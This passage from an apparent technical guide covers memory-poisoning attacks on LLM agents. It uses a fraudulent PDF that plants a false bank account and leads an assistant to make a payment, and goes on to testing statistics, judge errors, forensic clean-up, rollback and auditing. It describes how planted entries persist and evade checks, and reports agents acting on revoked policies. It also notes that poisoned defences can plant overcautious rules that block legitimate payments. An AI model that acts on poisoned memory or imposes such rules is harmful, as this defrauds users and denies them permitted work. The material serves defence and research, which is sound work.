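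In an article on the news site Stuff, the Regina researcher explains that some attacks looked like normal behaviour for much of the interaction. Slow-drift and backdoor attacks in particular could pass checks of individual steps until their effects appeared. An agent's behaviour could also look worrying at one stage and less so at the next, before the attack developed. A tester therefore shouldn't stop after one clean session or when the results seem to be improving.

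The article gives no success rates, and simulated attacks cannot show how common real ones are.

Checking only the memory store can overstate the danger of a bad entry. In *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, Arora and Menon trained an attacker that learned to plant credible, high-ranking entries. The assistant could look up the true value with a tool, and it often gave that value even after recalling the false one.

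### What zero successes can prove

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no success at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, p is 0.0099, or about 1 per cent. A handy approximation is 3/n.

| Independent trials without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
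|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 42 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even a 1 per cent success rate may be too high, because a fraudster who sent the PDF to 1,000 companies with the same assistant would expect to succeed at ten of them.

The trials also have to be independent. Spencer's error-free result for the graph design came from 42 trials, but these were 14 questions asked three times each. If the repeats always gave the same result, the upper bound on the error rate would be 19 per cent rather than 6.9. Likewise, uploading one PDF 300 times tests one wording thoroughly but gives little evidence about others, because the bound applies only to attacks like those in the test.

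Later stages have fewer trials. If the assistant stores the planted content in 10 per cent of 300 attempts, only 30 stored entries remain for the later sessions. If none of those 30 leads to harmful behaviour, the upper bound on the rate of harmful behaviour is 9.5 per cent. A tester can get more cases by placing entries directly in the store, as Pulipaka and colleagues did, but should also run some complete attacks from upload to payment.

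### Errors by a model acting as judge

Most studies use a language model to decide whether an attack succeeded. If p is the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the reported rate is

reported rate = sp + f(1 − p)

If 2 per cent of attacks succeed (p = 0.02), and the judge detects 90 per cent of successes (s = 0.9) but wrongly counts 5 per cent of failures as successes (f = 0.05), the measured success rate is 0.018 + 0.049, or 6.7 per cent. This is more than three times the true rate, and most of it comes from false positives. If half of attacks succeed, the measured rate is 47.5 per cent, which is nearly right. False positives therefore matter most when few attacks succeed, as should be the case with a good defence. If no attack succeeded in 300 trials, this judge would still count about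 15 successes.

Model judges can be far worse than that. Spencer cites an audit of the LoCoMo benchmark in which a model judge accepted 62.81 per cent of deliberately wrong answers. In Spencer's own nine-week test, a layered memory design scored higher than reading the whole transcript when one model judged the answers, but lower when a model from another family judged them.

To check a judge by hand, people should label a sample without seeing its verdicts. Suppose it reports 20 successes in 300 trials. Reviewers read all 20 and confirm 6. They also read 100 of the other 280, chosen at random, and find 1 success that the judge missed. The estimated number of successes is

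6 + 280 × 1/100 = 8.8

which is 2.9 per cent of the trials instead of the reported 6.7. Finding no missed successes in the 100 would still leave room for a miss rate of up to about 3 per cent.

Software can check some goals without a judge. For example, it can compare the account number in a draft payment with 4471, and a person can then read only the cases where the assistant mentioned the number without using it.

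### One document and eight entries

Suppose the company paid invoice 117 into account 4471 on 24 March, and the supplier complained a month later. The store now has three entries written directly from the PDF and five later ones.

| Entry | Text | Derived from |
|---|---|---|
| A | "The supplier's bank account is 4471." | the PDF |
| B | "The supplier changed banks on 1 March." | the PDF |
| C | "Delivery takes ten days." | the PDF |
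| D | "The company paid invoice 117 into account 4471." | A |
| E | "To pay this supplier, enter account 4471 and attach the invoice." | A and D |
| F | "Account 8820 is the supplier's former account." | B and the original entry for 8820 |
| G | "March payments included one to this supplier at account 4471." | D |
| H | "Order parts from this supplier at least ten days ahead." | C |

F is a genuine entry that the memory writer altered. C and H are true, and D correctly records a payment that should not have happened.

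| What the company deletes | What remains |
|---|---|
| the PDF only | all eight entries, six of which repeat or depend on the false claim |
| the PDF and A to C | five entries, four of which repeat or depend on the false claim |
| the PDF and A to H | no false claim, but also no delivery time, payment record or entry for 8820 |

Deleting the source therefore removes too little, and deleting everything derived from it removes too much.

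### The clean-up, step by step

The company should first ask its bank to recall the payment, because restoring the store won't recover the money. It should also save a copy of the store as evidence before changing it.

The search for the source works backwards from the payment. A log of recalled entries shows which ones were in context, and their provenance records lead to the PDF. The order of tool calls can also help. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, found that when agents look up email recipients through a visible memory tool, an attack can succeed only if the agent calls that tool before sending the email.

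Next, the company lists everything derived from the PDF. The software starts with A, B and C, adds the entries derived from them, and repeats this until it finds no more. If the store doesn't link entries to their sources, an investigator can compare copies of the store from before and after 3 March and search for the number 4471 and the supplier's name. The search may miss an entry that mentions only "the new account".

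All eight entries then go into quarantine, where investigators can read them but the assistant's search cannot return them. Lin and colleagues describe a similar rule in Zep's skill system. If someone deletes a record that a skill depends on, the system withdraws the skill from search until it is repaired. The company should also close open sessions, because a running plan or summary may still contain the account number.

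After that, the company restores the original text of F, so the store again lists 8820 as the supplier's account. A colleague checks C and H against a reliable source and releases them. The company moves D to the incident file with a note that the payment was fraudulent, so the assistant cannot treat it as a precedent. A, B, E and G stay in quarantine until the investigation ends.

Copies may survive outside the main list of entries. Lin and colleagues mention conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, lessons the agent has drawn from experience, shared stores and audit records. In the clerk's case, copies may also survive in the file library and any instruction files. Even if an ordinary search no longer returns 4471, a copy may remain. *MemCut*, a benchmark the survey describes, also gives a model the surviving records directly and tests whether it can recover the deleted information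 from them.

Finally, the company should repeat the related and unrelated sessions from the original test, and check the store again after several more updates. It should include harmless tasks, because a repair can cause new problems. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a defence that learns rules from real attacks can store one that still blocks the original attack but causes a lasting failure in availability. After this fraud, an overcautious rule might stop the assistant from preparing any payment to the supplier.

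### What a rollback has to restore

Instead of repairing entries one by one, a company can restore the whole store to an earlier version, which doesn't require knowing which entries were derived from which. But if the store has gained 400 entries since 3 March and eight of them need to be removed, restoring the 3 March version also deletes the 392 unrelated ones.

A rollback must also respect decisions made since the earlier version. Lin and colleagues express this as

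L(rollback(Mₜ, t₀)) = Pₜ(L(Mₜ₀))

where Mₜ₀ is the store at the earlier time t₀, L selects the part the assistant uses, and Pₜ applies the deletions and access rules in force now. If a former employee had the company delete a private phone number on 10 March, restoring the copy from 2 March would bring the number back. The software has to delete it again before the assistant can search the restored store.

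Without version history, deleting a bad entry cannot restore what was there before. If the memory writer deleted the entry for 8820 when 4471 arrived, removing 4471 leaves no account number. If it merged the false number with a genuine payment term of 30 days, deleting the merged entry also loses the term. The assistant may then take an account number from the next document that mentions one, which could be another copy of the PDF.

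The survey also reports a study of an agent that repeatedly turned its experiences into new skills. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, while removing all the skills derived from them recovered more, but not all of it. The second method assumed that every derived skill was known, which would seldom be true at a real company.

Deleting traced descendants can remove too much if the records are coarse. *LinEra*, another system in the survey, counts every source visible to the memory writer as a parent of the new entry. Researchers deleted 1 per cent of the messages in ten long conversations. When the writer had summarised whole sessions, this erased 73 per cent of the derived entries, and a measure of answer quality fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it had worked on four messages at a time, the deletion erased 3.8 per cent of the entries, and the measure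 fell from 31.8 to 30.7. Writing memories from small pieces of text therefore makes later deletion much less damaging. Software can also write new entries from the sources that remain.

### Auditing a store without a trail

If nobody recorded where entries came from, an auditor can look for those that caused the harm. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, combine two signals. The first comes from replaying the harmful session with one recalled entry removed:

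influence(m) = harm with all entries − harm without m

Harm is 1 if the harmful result occurs and 0 otherwise. The second signal is how strongly an entry contradicts others on similar subjects. The method scales both signals, weights them at 0.6 and 0.4, and removes the entries with the highest totals.

Tan and colleagues tested it on MINJA attacks with three older models. In question answering, with 20 per cent of entries poisoned, the attack's success rate fell from 50 to 70 per cent to zero on two models and to 10 per cent on the third. On a shopping agent with 15 per cent of entries poisoned, the rate fell from 80 per cent or more to zero on all three. Deleting the same number of entries at random made little difference, and using either signal alone still let 28 to 50 per cent of attacks succeed.

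The method stopped working when about a quarter of the store was poisoned. Even after the clean-up, attacks then succeeded 40 to 70 per cent of the time in question answering and 80 to 87 per cent in shopping. Tan and colleagues explain that the poisoned entries begin to support one another, and suggest a rollback when this happens. The results also depended on the weights. When the first signal had a weight of 0.4 or 0.8, 19 to 40 per cent of attacks survived even at the lower levels of poisoning. A company would not know the best setting for its own store.

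Replaying a session without one entry can miss that entry's effect when other entries support it, as in the clerk's store. A, D, E and G all contain 4471. If the assistant recalls all four, it still pays into that account when any one of them is removed, so each has an influence of 1 − 1 = 0. The four also agree with one another, and the altered F no longer contradicts them. The eight entries may be a tiny part of the whole store but most of what it contains about this supplier. Removing related entries as a group before replaying the session could reveal their joint effect.

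This kind of audit also needs a known harmful event, so it would miss a false account that the assistant had not yet used.

### Withdrawn and corrected documents

Legitimate documents go out of date too. If the supplier sends a corrected PDF with a delivery time of 14 days, the assistant should stop using entries C and H. The company can find them with the same list of derived entries, but it has no reason to distrust the rest of the old PDF.

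Many memory systems, including Graphiti, keep outdated entries and mark them as invalid. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether five such systems prevent the agent from acting on outdated entries. They stored an old policy that permitted a harmful action, such as a single reviewer approving a software release, along with a newer policy that forbade it.

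Graphiti by default, and Mem0 with one setting changed, returned the old policy despite its mark. Both ranked it above its replacement in every scenario, perhaps because the old rules used more absolute wording. Across nine models, agents took the harmful action in 43.1 per cent of 1,620 trials. The models received the text of both policies but not the marks, so their input did not show which policy was current.

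| Defence | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Instruction to ignore outdated facts | 37.2% |
| Check on the agent's chosen action | 18.1% |
| Filter that removes marked entries before the model reads them | 0% |

The filter works only if the system has marked the old entry and exposes the mark to the application. When Shen and colleagues supplied the change as ordinary text, Graphiti marked the old policy in four of nine scenarios and Zep in six, but Zep does not pass the mark to the application. Mem0, LangMem and Cognee did not mark it in any scenario. A company that withdraws a document should therefore mark or remove the affected entries itself rather than rely on the memory writer to detect a correction.

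Shen and colleagues also built a guard that looks for conflicting entries and withholds the older one, even if neither is marked. With Mem0, it prevented every harmful action when the change arrived as ordinary text. It also withheld some current facts, including 6 of 15 in one set-up. An early version estimated an entry's age from its place in the search results. On a store without dates, this version withheld the current policy, and the rate of harmful actions rose from zero to 100 per cent.

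Preferring the newer entry is right for the delivery time. For the bank account, however, it would withhold 8820 and leave the model with 4471, unless the software also checked the source's authority.
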